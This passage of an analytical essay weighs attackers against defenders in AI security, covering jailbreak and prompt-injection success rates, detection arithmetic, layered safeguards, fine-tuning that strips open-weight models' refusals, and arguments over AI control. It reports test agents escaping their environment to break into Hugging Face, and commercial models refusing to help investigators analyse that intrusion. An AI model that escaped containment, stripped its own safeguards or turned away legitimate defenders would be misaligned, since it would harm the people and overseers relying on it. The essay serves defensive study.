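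Attackers can also test attacks on a private copy of the product and publish only the ones that work. The contest's average success rate includes the weak attempts that such an attacker would discard. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude or GPT model that each had beaten, at least half worked again. For Opus 4.5, this is about 100 times the average rate of 0.5%. A company that multiplied the number of readers by the average rate would greatly underestimate the damage from an attack that someone had already tested.

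This comparison probably exaggerates what a public web page could do. The contestants wrote each attack for a particular conversation, whereas visitors to a web page have given their agents many different tasks. An instruction that works when an agent is comparing hotel prices may fail when it is checking a quotation. The true rate for a well-tested page probably lies between the average and the rerun rate, depending on how similar the visitors' tasks are.

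### Forecasting failures that a small test misses

A developer might test a model on a few thousand requests before releasing it to people who will send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to estimate how the model will behave at the larger scale.

Counting failures is not enough, because the small test may not contain any. The researchers instead estimated the probability that each test request would produce the unwanted behaviour. If one request had a one-in-a-thousand chance and another a one-in-a-billion chance, both would look harmless after ten tries, but the first would be far more worrying.

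The researchers then looked at the highest of these probabilities. As a developer samples more requests, the highest probability found tends to rise, and extreme value theory describes how. Engineers use this branch of statistics to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. After a suitable transformation of the data, the researchers fitted a line to the most dangerous requests in the test and extended it to larger numbers of requests. The forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested, for behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis.

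The method assumes that requests after release will resemble those in the test, and that the pattern among the worst test requests continues beyond them. The first assumption is reasonable for ordinary users who find a failure by accident, but much weaker for attackers, who look for requests that the testers didn't think of. Flood statistics don't have to account for this, because floods don't adapt to the defences built against them.

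*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) measured and forecast the effect of repeating a forbidden request. A program made random changes to the request, such as altering its capital letters, and resubmitted it until the model complied. Within 10,000 attempts per request, this succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The share of requests that had succeeded, *S*, rose with the number of attempts, *k*, and −log *S* roughly followed the power law *a* × *k*<sup>−*b*</sup>, where *a* and *b* are constants.

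This was puzzling because the chance that every attempt on a single request fails ought to shrink exponentially, as (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that individual requests do behave exponentially. The power law appears when researchers average over many requests, if enough of them have a very small *p*. Attacks on the easy requests soon succeed, and the remaining requests take more and more attempts. The same explanation applies to the Opus 4.5 results, except that here the hard requests are very hard to break rather than impossible.

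That difference matters a great deal for a forecast. The table applies three assumptions to Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.5 and extends each of them to 1,000 attempts:

| Attempts | Measured | Same chance in every scenario | 37% of scenarios unbreakable | Power law fitted at 10 and 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% | 63% |
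| 1,000 | not reported | almost 100% | 63% | 82% |

The measurements rule out the assumption of equal chances. They fit the assumption of unbreakable scenarios better than this power law, whose prediction for a single attempt is too high. But power laws often describe only the later part of a curve, so this one could still be right for larger numbers of attempts. The difference matters to a company deciding whether to limit customers to 100 attempts. If the remaining scenarios are unbreakable, allowing 1,000 attempts adds no risk, but under the power law an attacker would break about half of them.

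Both forecasts also assume that the available attacks stay the same. The contestant whose template worked in 21 scenarios raised the chance of success for everyone who could copy it, and a curve fitted to earlier attempts would not have predicted when that would happen.

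## When the attacker is the one with a single chance

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that a failed attempt does the attacker no harm. That holds for a contestant who can send 300 useless emails without penalty, but a spy inside a company's network may lose weeks of work if a single action reveals them. Some security specialists have therefore reversed the usual saying, arguing that the intruder has to get every step right because the defender needs to notice only one mistake.

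### The steps of an intrusion

Intruders have "no inherent advantage over defenders", according to Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. The three worked for the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin and were writing about well-funded groups that try to break into the same organisation again and again, sometimes for years. They divided an intrusion into seven steps and called the sequence a kill chain, adapting a military term:

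1. Reconnaissance: the intruder chooses a target and collects information such as email addresses.
2. Weaponisation: the intruder hides a malicious program in a harmless-looking file.
3. Delivery: the file reaches the target, often as an email attachment.
4. Exploitation: the file takes advantage of a flaw in the software, or of the person who opens it, to run the intruder's code.
5. Installation: the code installs a backdoor so that the intruder can return.
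6. Command and control: the infected machine contacts the intruder and waits for orders.
7. Actions on objectives: the intruder steals the files or does whatever else they came to do.

The intruder has to complete all seven steps, so a defender who blocks any one of them stops the attempt. Even an intruder with an 80% chance of completing each step would complete all seven only 21% of the time.

A prompt injection can have a much shorter chain. The Copilot flaw EchoLeak needed one email and no click, and the attacker didn't need to install anything because the assistant already had access to the data. With three steps instead of seven, the same 80% chance of success at each step gives the attacker a 51% chance overall.

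Hutchins and colleagues illustrate their argument with three attacks on Lockheed Martin in March 2009. On 3 March, five people received an email about an aerospace conference. The attached document exploited a flaw that Adobe had announced but not yet fixed. A second email came the next day from the same sender, with a new subject but the same exploit and backdoor. The third, on 23 March, had a different sender, different recipients and an attached presentation about celebrities without makeup. The presentation exploited a PowerPoint flaw that Microsoft didn't know about.

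However, the intruders sent the third email through the same internet address as the second and reused the backdoor from both earlier attacks. The defenders recognised these and stopped the attack, although they had no defence against the new flaw.

In this account, defenders as well as attackers learn from failed attempts. Hutchins and colleagues therefore want analysts to study attacks that a filter has blocked and work out what the later steps would have been. If staff just delete a malicious email, they may not recognise the same backdoor when it arrives by another route.

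The three attacks are weak evidence about how often this works. Lockheed Martin chose the example and had a specialist team, and a company can't write a case study of an intrusion it never noticed. The intruders could also have changed their internet address and backdoor each time. Hutchins and colleagues attribute such reuse to cost, convenience or ignorance, and AI may reduce the cost by rewriting an attacker's tools for every attempt.

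AI intruders still have trouble with long chains of steps. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network, The Last Ones, that takes 32 steps to compromise. Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete it, did so in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average. A program that completed each step 96% of the time would finish the chain in about 27% of attempts, close to the model's 3 in 10.

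### The intruder's dilemma

Security specialists also call the single-success asymmetry the defender's dilemma. In *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009), the security writer Richard Bejtlich contrasted it with an "intruder's dilemma", in which the defender has to detect only one sign of the intruder's presence to start responding. Each additional machine the intruder enters adds more signs, so larger intrusions are easier to notice.

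Repeated attempts then favour the defender. If each of 32 steps independently has a 5% chance of raising an alarm, the intruder has a 19% chance of finishing unnoticed. At 1% per step, that chance rises to 72%.

How long an attack must last also matters. In *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), Bejtlich argues that intruders generally cannot hide perfectly and continuously. This is a bigger problem for a spy who wants to read a company's email for a year than for a thief who needs an email assistant to send one contract, because the theft may be over before anyone could react.

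Bejtlich points out that detection depends on how much the defenders can see, and that the security team often doesn't control the computers it has to watch. If nobody logs an assistant's tool calls, for example, the assistant could send out a hundred files without leaving a detectable trace.

A sign also has to stand out from false alarms. Suppose a company's assistants take a million harmless actions a day and a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them. Staff would get 1,000 false alarms a day. If the detector also caught five of ten malicious actions one day, only five of that day's 1,005 alerts would be real. The detector would have flagged the intruder, but staff might not find those five alerts in time to respond.

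### Success before detection

In a simple model of repeated attacks, each try succeeds with probability *p* and, independently, the company detects it with probability *d* and closes the attacker's account. The attacker continues until a try succeeds or the account is closed.

Let *W* be the chance that the attacker succeeds before losing the account. The first try succeeds with probability *p*. With probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), it fails but goes unnoticed, which puts the attacker back at the start with the same chance *W*. Therefore

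*W* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*W*,

which gives

*W* = *p* / (*p* + *d* − *pd*).

If *p* is 0.2% and *d* is 5%, *W* is about 3.9%, and one account lasts about 19 tries on average. Without detection, the same attacker would almost certainly succeed eventually.

The formula counts a try as a success for the attacker even if the company detects it at the same moment, because closing an account doesn't bring back a stolen contract. If detection also blocks the try, the numerator becomes *p*(1 − *d*) and the attacker's chance is 3.7%.

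When *p* and *d* are both small, *W* is close to *p*/(*p* + *d*), so it depends on how much more likely detection is than success. A 5% detection rate is a strong defence if only one try in 500 works, but if one try in 20 works, the attacker's chance is 51%.

Closing an account ends the attack only if the attacker can't open another. If an attacker has 100 accounts and the company treats each as a separate customer, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *W*)<sup>100</sup>, or about 98%. The table keeps *p* at 0.2%:

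| Chance of detecting each try | Attacker's chance with 1 account | With 10 unlinked accounts | With 100 unlinked accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 17% | 84% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 3.9% | 32% | 98% |
| 20% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 3.9% | 33% |

An attacker with 100 accounts has a one-in-three chance of succeeding even against a detector that catches half of all tries. A company can do much better by linking the accounts through the kind of reused traces that exposed the intruders at Lockheed Martin. Accounts might share a payment card or an internet address, or send prompts with the same unusual wording.

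The company doesn't have to link accounts perfectly. Suppose that each time it closes an account, it has a probability *L* of connecting it to the attacker's other accounts and closing them all. By the same reasoning as before, the attacker's overall chance of success is *W*/(*W* + *L* − *WL*), even with unlimited accounts. If *L* is only 10%, that chance is 29%, compared with 98% for 100 accounts that the company can't link. If *L* is 50%, it is 7.4%.

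The model leaves out learning, which helps both sides. An attacker can use lessons from one account in the next, so *p* may rise, while a company that studies its failed attackers may raise *d*. The model also fits jailbreaks better than prompt injections, because someone who sends malicious emails may have no account to close. The nearest equivalent to closing an account is recognising similar emails and keeping them away from every assistant.

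### Attacks that two safeguards both miss

A company can also make an attacker get past more than one safeguard. The share of attacks that two safeguards both miss is the first one's miss rate multiplied by the share of attacks missed by the first that the second also misses. If each safeguard misses 10% of all attacks, together they miss 1% only if the second misses 10% of the attacks that got past the first.

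If the safeguards fail independently, that share is 10% and the combined miss rate is 1%. If the same attacks get past both, the share is 100% and the second safeguard adds nothing, so the combined rate remains 10%. The share could also be zero, if the second safeguard caught everything that got past the first. The individual miss rates are the same in all three cases, so the company has to test the safeguards together to find the combined rate.

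An adaptive attacker makes independence harder to achieve by looking for an attack that fools both safeguards. Nasr and colleagues found that such attackers could still get past stacked detectors. One probable reason is that the detectors all examine the same incoming text, so an email that reads like an ordinary office notice may fool several of them.

Anthropic's browser tests of July 2026 combined checks at two different points, with probes on the web pages that the model read and a classifier on the actions it tried to take. Professional red-teamers supplied the attacks, with ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios, and a program checked whether the model had done what the attacker wanted. For models with thinking turned on, Anthropic reported these results:

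| Model | Successful attempts, no added safeguards | Successful attempts, both checks | Scenarios broken, no added safeguards | Scenarios broken, both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The result for Opus 4.8 is better evidence for the safeguards than the perfect result for Opus 5. Opus 5 resisted most of the attacks by itself, so the safeguards were needed in only 11 scenarios. They stopped the attacks in all 11, but they could still miss attacks in up to 24% of such scenarios. On Opus 4.8, about 406 of the 1,290 attempts succeeded without the safeguards and one succeeded with them.

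Anthropic says the two layers "fail independently" because one examines incoming data and the other outgoing actions. That is a plausible reason for them to fail on different attacks. For example, a web page can disguise an instruction as a routine notice, but the second layer may still detect that the resulting action would send a private file to a stranger. But these tests give only the combined result, so they don't show whether the failures were statistically independent.

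In separate coding tests without the classifier, the probes cut the share of successful attempts on Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09%, so they missed about 30% of the attacks that would have worked. If they missed the same share in the browser tests, the classifier for actions must have stopped more than 99% of the remaining attacks. Alternatively, the probes may work better on web pages than on code.

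The browser results are compatible with those of Nasr and colleagues, who tuned their attacks against the defences. Anthropic does not say whether its red-teamers had practised against the two checks or only against the models. An attacker who knew about the classifier might choose a harmful action that looks routine, such as marking an urgent email as read.

### Rehearsal on a copy

A low *p* and a high *d* protect a company only from attackers who practise on the company itself. Attackers can often practise elsewhere, without risk of alerting the company, and make their first live try a good one.

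Bejtlich (2009) warned in *The Problem with Automated Defenses* that automated defences are the easiest to penetrate because an intruder can keep trying to get past them. An attacker can do this in private against any filter that is on sale.

When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude or GPT models, at least half of them worked again. Under the earlier formula, an attacker who starts with an attack that works 50% of the time has a 95% chance of winning before detection if the company detects 5% of tries (*d* = 5%). Raising *d* to 50% reduces the attacker's chance only to 67%.

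Practice on a merely similar model may help much less. In Anthropic's coding tests, the automated attacker Shade had trained on the same scenarios but against earlier models, and only 0.56% of its attempts on Opus 5 worked. At that rate, with a *d* of 5%, it would have about a 10% chance of succeeding before detection. An attacker who kept only the best attacks from rehearsal would presumably do better than this average.

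Attackers who rehearse on a hosted product may also reveal themselves to the company that runs it. The company could notice an account whose fake mailbox receives hundreds of slightly different malicious emails, before the intended victim sees any. An attacker who practises with an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no such trace.

Some defences are difficult to rehearse against because they exist only at the target. An attacker can't buy a copy of a company's decoy credentials, its own alert rules or the habits of its staff. The later steps of an intrusion also take place in an unfamiliar network that even a well-practised intruder has to explore. The intruder's dilemma is therefore a bigger problem for an attacker who wants to spread through a company than for one whose whole attack is a single email.

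### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, a group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a malicious dataset caused the company's processing software to run the intruders' code. The agents then collected login credentials and moved into several groups of internal servers over a weekend.

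The company recorded more than 17,000 events in the agents' activity log. Its first warning came from a detection system that uses a language model to separate real signs of trouble from everyday noise. The system connected several of these signs and flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse the log, which took hours instead of the usual days.

The intruders were OpenAI test agents. According to OpenAI, they had escaped their test environment through an unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program for storing software packages. Agents had already used Artifactory in May to communicate with one another in unexpected ways, and had compromised it in early July, causing an outage. Both episodes were possible warnings before the agents reached Hugging Face.

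The agents had about two and a half days inside the network, which seems to weaken this incident as an example of the intruder's dilemma, even though they took many actions and the defenders caught them. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage* reports that by the time Hugging Face cut the agents off, they had stolen credentials, read an internal database, reached source code and gained administrative control over several groups of servers.

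The agents took so many actions that most of them probably had almost no chance of triggering a response. If each of 17,000 actions had independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of doing so, the agents would have had about a one-in-24-million chance of continuing that long. But the actions were not independent. The detection system may have missed thousands of them for the same reason, or it may have raised an early alert that nobody read until later.

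Hugging Face says it has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend may have delayed its response. The company has not said how many of the actions achieved anything, although its analysts had to separate real damage from decoy activity. A noisy intruder is easier to detect than a quiet one, but detection helps only if somebody responds before the intruder has finished.

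### Test networks with nobody watching

Tests of AI models as intruders usually leave out detection. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) covers the institute's hardest simulated network, which had stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised it. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks.

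Thesis9 reports in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. In an earlier comparison of open-weight models with the leading ones, the AI Security Institute had acknowledged a similar limitation across its test networks, which lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and where models were not penalised for setting off alerts.

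These tests set *d* to zero in the formula. They show that the newest models can reliably complete a long chain of steps, which removes much of the protection that the chain's length used to provide. They don't measure how often a real security team would notice the models. A model that succeeds in all 12 runs might set off an alarm within minutes in a well-monitored company, or it might not set off any.

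The tests give some idea of how fast a team would have to react. Thesis9 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. If an intruder worked at that speed overnight, a company that reviewed its alerts each morning could detect every step but respond too late to stop the attack.

### Whether AI favours the defender

Google argued in *Secure, Empower, Advance* (2024) that AI could reverse the defender's dilemma. It gave three reasons for the attacker's advantage. Most organisations that hold something worth stealing have no security experts. Those that do have experts must watch everything at once, while an attacker can concentrate on one target. Attackers can also keep the flaws they find secret, sometimes for years.

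AI could reduce each of these inequalities. It could give a small firm some of the expertise it can't afford, sort through alerts that overwhelm human staff, and find and fix flaws before attackers use them. Google's evidence included results from its malware-scanning service, VirusTotal, where AI detected up to 70% more malicious scripts than traditional methods alone. That figure is a best case from a company that sells security products, but it is plausible that AI helps defenders in this way, and Hugging Face's experience supports it.

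Attackers can use AI too, so better detection may not reduce their overall chance of success. In the earlier example, a 70% improvement in detection would raise *d* from 5% to 8.5% and lower the attacker's chance of success from 3.9% to 2.3%. If AI also doubled *p* to 0.4%, the attacker's chance would be 4.5%, slightly higher than before either side had AI.

In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports why Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. An attacking program gets a clear signal when an attack works, which automated tools need in order to improve. A defending program often gets no such signal when it succeeds. It also acts on live systems, where a bad patch or a mistaken firewall rule can cause the disruption the defender wanted to prevent, so a person has to approve and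 take responsibility for each action.

When Hugging Face's staff submitted the intruders' commands to commercial AI models for analysis, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff had to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers instead. Hugging Face recommends that companies have such a model ready before an incident.

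Evidence from late 2026 suggests that AI is helping both defenders and attackers. Richard Horne, who heads the National Cyber Security Centre, said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month. Horne also warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later the centre said it had seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that none of the weaknesses involved were new, so many of the victims may have lacked basic protection rather than better AI.

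Chismon suggests starting automated defence with low-risk uses, and his agency has published a way to judge each action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By those criteria, a company might let a program suspend a suspicious account for an hour without asking anyone, because an innocent customer would lose little, but it would want a person to decide whether to shut down the mail server.

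## Whether the defender gets a second chance

Companies survive successful attacks, and many repair the product and go on selling it. A defender's first failure therefore need not be its last, despite the single-success asymmetry. Its prospects after an attack depend on whether anyone can undo the loss, whether the company can fix the weakness, and whether it discovers the attack in time to do either.

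A defender can get a second chance in some respects but not others, even within a single incident. After an email assistant leaks a contract, for example, the company can probably fix the weakness but not undo the leak. If nobody checks what the assistant sent, the company may not know that it has anything to fix.

### Five failures compared

| Failure | Can anyone undo the loss? | Can the company fix the weakness? | Will it find out in time? |
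|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives an offensive reply | Mostly, with an apology | Partly, by making such replies rarer | Usually, because the user complains |
| An agent makes a mistaken payment | Sometimes, if a bank or exchange acts quickly | Usually, for example by requiring approval | Often, but perhaps after the money has moved on |
| An assistant leaks private data | No, though some data loses its value | Usually | Often not |
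| A thief copies a model's weights | No | Only for later models | Often not |
| A developer releases an open-weight model | No | Only in later versions | Rarely |

Leaks are hard to notice because copying a file leaves the original where it was. How much a leak matters afterwards depends on the data. A company can cancel a leaked password in minutes, but it can't replace a patient's leaked medical history.

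Someone who steals a model's weights (its trained parameters) can run the model without the developer's classifiers, account checks or logs. The developer can close the route that the thief used, but this protects only the models that the thief hasn't copied yet.

### Open-weight release as a single chance

The clearest case of a single chance is the release of an open-weight model, which the developer chooses to do. The developer can later take down the download page and publish a safer version, but the old copies stay on other people's computers. It has no accounts to suspend and no record of what people do with the model. It does decide when to release the model, so it can test for as long as it likes beforehand.

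The main thing to test is what happens when somebody alters the model. Companies often adapt a model to their own work by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a fairly small set of examples. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users have neither the skill nor the desire to remove safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated people who have both. But some users may weaken safeguards by accident. According to *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well safeguards survive such changes, a few harmful examples can suppress refusals, and even fine-tuning on harmless material can make safeguards unreliable.

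OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models for deliberate misuse before releasing them in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe fine-tuning gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to break into a prepared system.

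The altered models performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that fell short of "High" on the company's scale of dangerous capability. gpt-oss might let people do slightly more in biology than other open-weight models, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

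This was a much harder test than trying jailbreaks on the finished model, because the testers had full control of the weights and used OpenAI's own training software. Few attackers could have done better at the time. But people who downloaded gpt-oss in 2025 can attack it years later with better methods and more computing power, and OpenAI can't take back the weights if they succeed.

The comparison with other open-weight models can also understate the risk. If every developer releases a model slightly more capable than the last, each can truthfully say that its own release adds little, even though the total increase is large. On the other hand, an old model matters less once attackers can download a better one.

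OpenAI's is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer is known to have reported fine-tuning it for harm before release, according to the review *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (August 2026).

### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

A developer would have less need for a second chance if attackers couldn't remove a model's safeguards. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) examines two attempts to build lasting safeguards, TAR and SEAM, and shows that simple attacks defeat both. In TAR, the developer repeatedly simulates a harmful fine-tuning attack during training, measures how harmful the model has become, and adjusts the original parameters so that the next simulated attack achieves less. SEAM is designed so that harmful fine-tuning leaves the attacker with a damaged model.

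Developers can also try to make a trained model "unlearn" a dangerous subject, so that it has nothing to reveal even if it stops refusing. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that these techniques tend to hide knowledge rather than remove it. Researchers have undone the effects of some of the best techniques by fine-tuning the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Even complete removal might not be enough, because a capable model can use information that an attacker puts in the prompt.

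Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data from the start. O'Brien and colleagues reported that a model trained this way was harder to fine-tune for harmful uses. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions whether the missing knowledge caused this resistance. It reproduces the apparent resistance with little effort in a model trained on unfiltered data, just by rewriting the parameters without changing what the model computes.

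A toy example shows how that is possible. Suppose a model has one parameter, *w*, and outputs *w*. The developer could instead store *v* = 100*w* and output *v*/100. The two models behave identically, but an ordinary training step changes the second model's output 10,000 times less, because the step is 100 times smaller and its effect on the output is then divided by 100. The second model would seem far more resistant to an attacker who counted training steps, but an attacker who understood the trick could take bigger steps.

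Filtering may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as making a model less helpful to people who never alter it. But a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights should assume for now that a determined attacker will remove its safeguards, and ask, as OpenAI did, how dangerous the model would be without them.

### The Binance theft

Thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, an accusation North Korea denies. Binance says the theft followed months of preparation, according to AsiaOne's summary, *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026).

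In June, a developer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets, which store the exchange's cryptocurrency, downloaded a tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the developer's credentials, but the attackers had been able to learn who worked on the wallets. In September, another engineer interviewed for a job at a fake company and downloaded malicious code. On 20 October, the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used one of those systems to start the theft.

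The attackers took four minutes to remove 233 million units of the currency XRP from five wallets. An internal alert led Binance to suspend withdrawals, but this didn't block every route. While the theft continued, its staff had to devise new procedures for revoking the attackers' permissions. The last transfer came nearly four hours after the first.

Recovering the money then depended on speed. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reports that an automated operation passed the funds through about 12,000 wallets, moving to a new one every 25 seconds. If an exchange took an hour to freeze one wallet, the money could have passed through 144 more. Some trading platforms also said they were decentralised and couldn't block anyone's transactions. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, thought about half the money had moved so many times that recovering more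 would be extremely difficult.

Binance said that it and others had frozen about $2.85 billion, 45% of the total. By 12 November the FBI had seized more than $1.2 billion and Binance had replaced everything its customers lost, according to Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist*. The seized money was part of the frozen amount, and four days later *Binance Hack Money* (Stone, 2026) reported that the government had returned none of it.

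The customers got their money back because Binance had the reserves to pay them. A smaller exchange might have gone bankrupt and left them with the loss. Binance itself probably lost more than half the money permanently.

Binance also had an earlier chance to stop the attackers, when it discovered the tampered tool in June. It repaired the damage it knew about but couldn't take back what the attackers might have learned about its staff. Binance says it blocked 57 other suspected North Korean threats in 2026, so its defences worked most of the time. The company can close the routes used in October, but attackers will keep offering its engineers fake jobs.

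### Yudkowsky's first critical try

Some people think humanity will get only one chance with very powerful AI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that developers will have to align such a system (give it goals that are safe for people) on the "first critical try".

Researchers can safely learn from mistakes only with AIs too weak to kill everyone. At some point, they will have to rely on the methods they developed on weak AIs for one that is strong enough to do so. The strong AI will differ from those they have tested, and it may behave well in tests because it understands that its developers would correct it otherwise. If the methods then fail, nobody will be left to improve them. Yudkowsky thinks people could probably solve alignment with enough time and unlimited retries, as they have solved problems in other sciences, but he doesn't expect them to get the retries.

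In his reply to Yudkowsky, *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that a bad enough failure would be final, but disagrees that researchers can learn little before then. He argues that they can study how weaker models fail, including models that deceive their testers, and improve their methods by trial and error. Yudkowsky answers that these methods may work on weak AIs only because those AIs are weak, so the evidence could stop applying just when it matters most.

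Another reply is that a failed attempt might have consequences for a hostile AI too. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues tested ways to get useful work from a model that might be trying to cause harm. For example, a weaker but trusted model checked its code and sent the most suspicious parts to people for review. A single mistake could expose an AI that sabotaged code, as it can expose Bejtlich's intruder, and the developer could then stop using the AI and study what it had done. This reply is strongest for AIs that are capable enough to be useful but not to defeat the checks, whereas Yudkowsky mainly worries about the more capable AIs that come after them.

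So the disagreement is largely about how far lessons from weaker AIs carry over and how much warning people will get. The security of today's products doesn't settle it. After an attack on a product, the company normally survives to repair it, and customers can still complain. Binance reopened for deposits and withdrawals within days of what may be the largest theft in history. Such recoveries don't refute Yudkowsky, who is writing about a failure that nobody survives, but his argument also gives no reason to think a company can't recover from a stolen contract or an insulting chatbot.

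### Notice, reproduce, patch and retest

To repair a product after an attack, a company has to notice what happened, reproduce it, patch the weakness and test the fix. The company is exposed from the time an attacker first exploits the weakness until the fix reaches its users.

If an attack has *v* new victims a day and the exposure lasts *T* days, it has about *vT* victims in total. If a company takes ten days to notice an attack, one to reproduce it, three to write a patch and one to test it, the exposure lasts 15 days. Halving the time it takes to write the patch would reduce the number of victims by 10%, while halving the time it takes to notice the attack would reduce it by a third. Many companies could therefore prevent more harm by checking their logs for attacks than by hiring faster programmers.

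A company can also stop the harm before the patch is ready. It might switch off the email assistant's ability to send mail for a day, which would annoy customers but leave the attacker with nothing to exploit. This works best if the company has prepared the switch in advance.

Randomness in a model's output makes it harder to reproduce an attack and to check that a patch stops it. If an attack used to work 10% of the time, 20 failures in a row after the patch are weak evidence that the patch works, because an unpatched model would produce the same result 12% of the time (0.9<sup>20</sup>). The engineers would need 29 consecutive failures to bring that chance below 5%. They would also have to try reworded versions of the attack and check that the assistant still did its normal work.

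### Learning from a few observed attacks

A company that discovers a new jailbreak may have only one example of it, while attackers are already writing variations. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues tested whether defenders could block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing so little of it. They used a language model to write many jailbreaks similar to the observed one, then trained a classifier on them.

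Given one example of each type of jailbreak, the best method tested reduced the success rate of further attacks of the same types by a factor of more than 240, and that of a separate set of less similar attacks by a factor of more than 15. An attack that had worked 24% of the time would drop to about 0.1% in the first case and 1.6% in the second. But if each attempt had an independent 1.6% chance, someone who tried 100 times would still have about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. The method also can't help against a jailbreak that its inventor keeps secret.

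*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) similarly concludes, from Microsoft's red-teaming experience, that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. It recommends "break-fix" cycles, in which red-teamers attack a product, developers fix the weaknesses found, and the red-teamers attack it again. Microsoft did this with its Phi-3 language models. Nobody can guarantee that every attack will fail, so the goal is to make an attack cost more than it is worth. The paper also warns that a fix can introduce new risks, which is a good reason to repeat the whole test rather than just the attack that prompted the fix.

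Some weaknesses the red team found were easier to repair. One video-processing product used an outdated piece of ordinary software, which the developers could replace with a newer version.

OpenAI has automated part of this cycle for the agent in its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning. This model writes a prompt injection, tries it on a simulated copy of the agent, and uses a record of the agent's reasoning and actions to revise the attack.

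In one example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office message, the agent sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against attacks like this, strengthened the safeguards around it and released the update in December 2025.

The attacker found strategies that OpenAI had not seen from its human red team or in outside reports, which gave the company a chance to fix weaknesses before anyone exploited them. OpenAI did not publish success rates from before and after the update, so it is hard to judge how much the training helped. The company said that prompt injection, like fraud against people, would probably never go away completely. Gray Swan's later results for GPT-5.6 Sol support that view, though they covered the model rather than the browser.

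### The suspension of Fable 5

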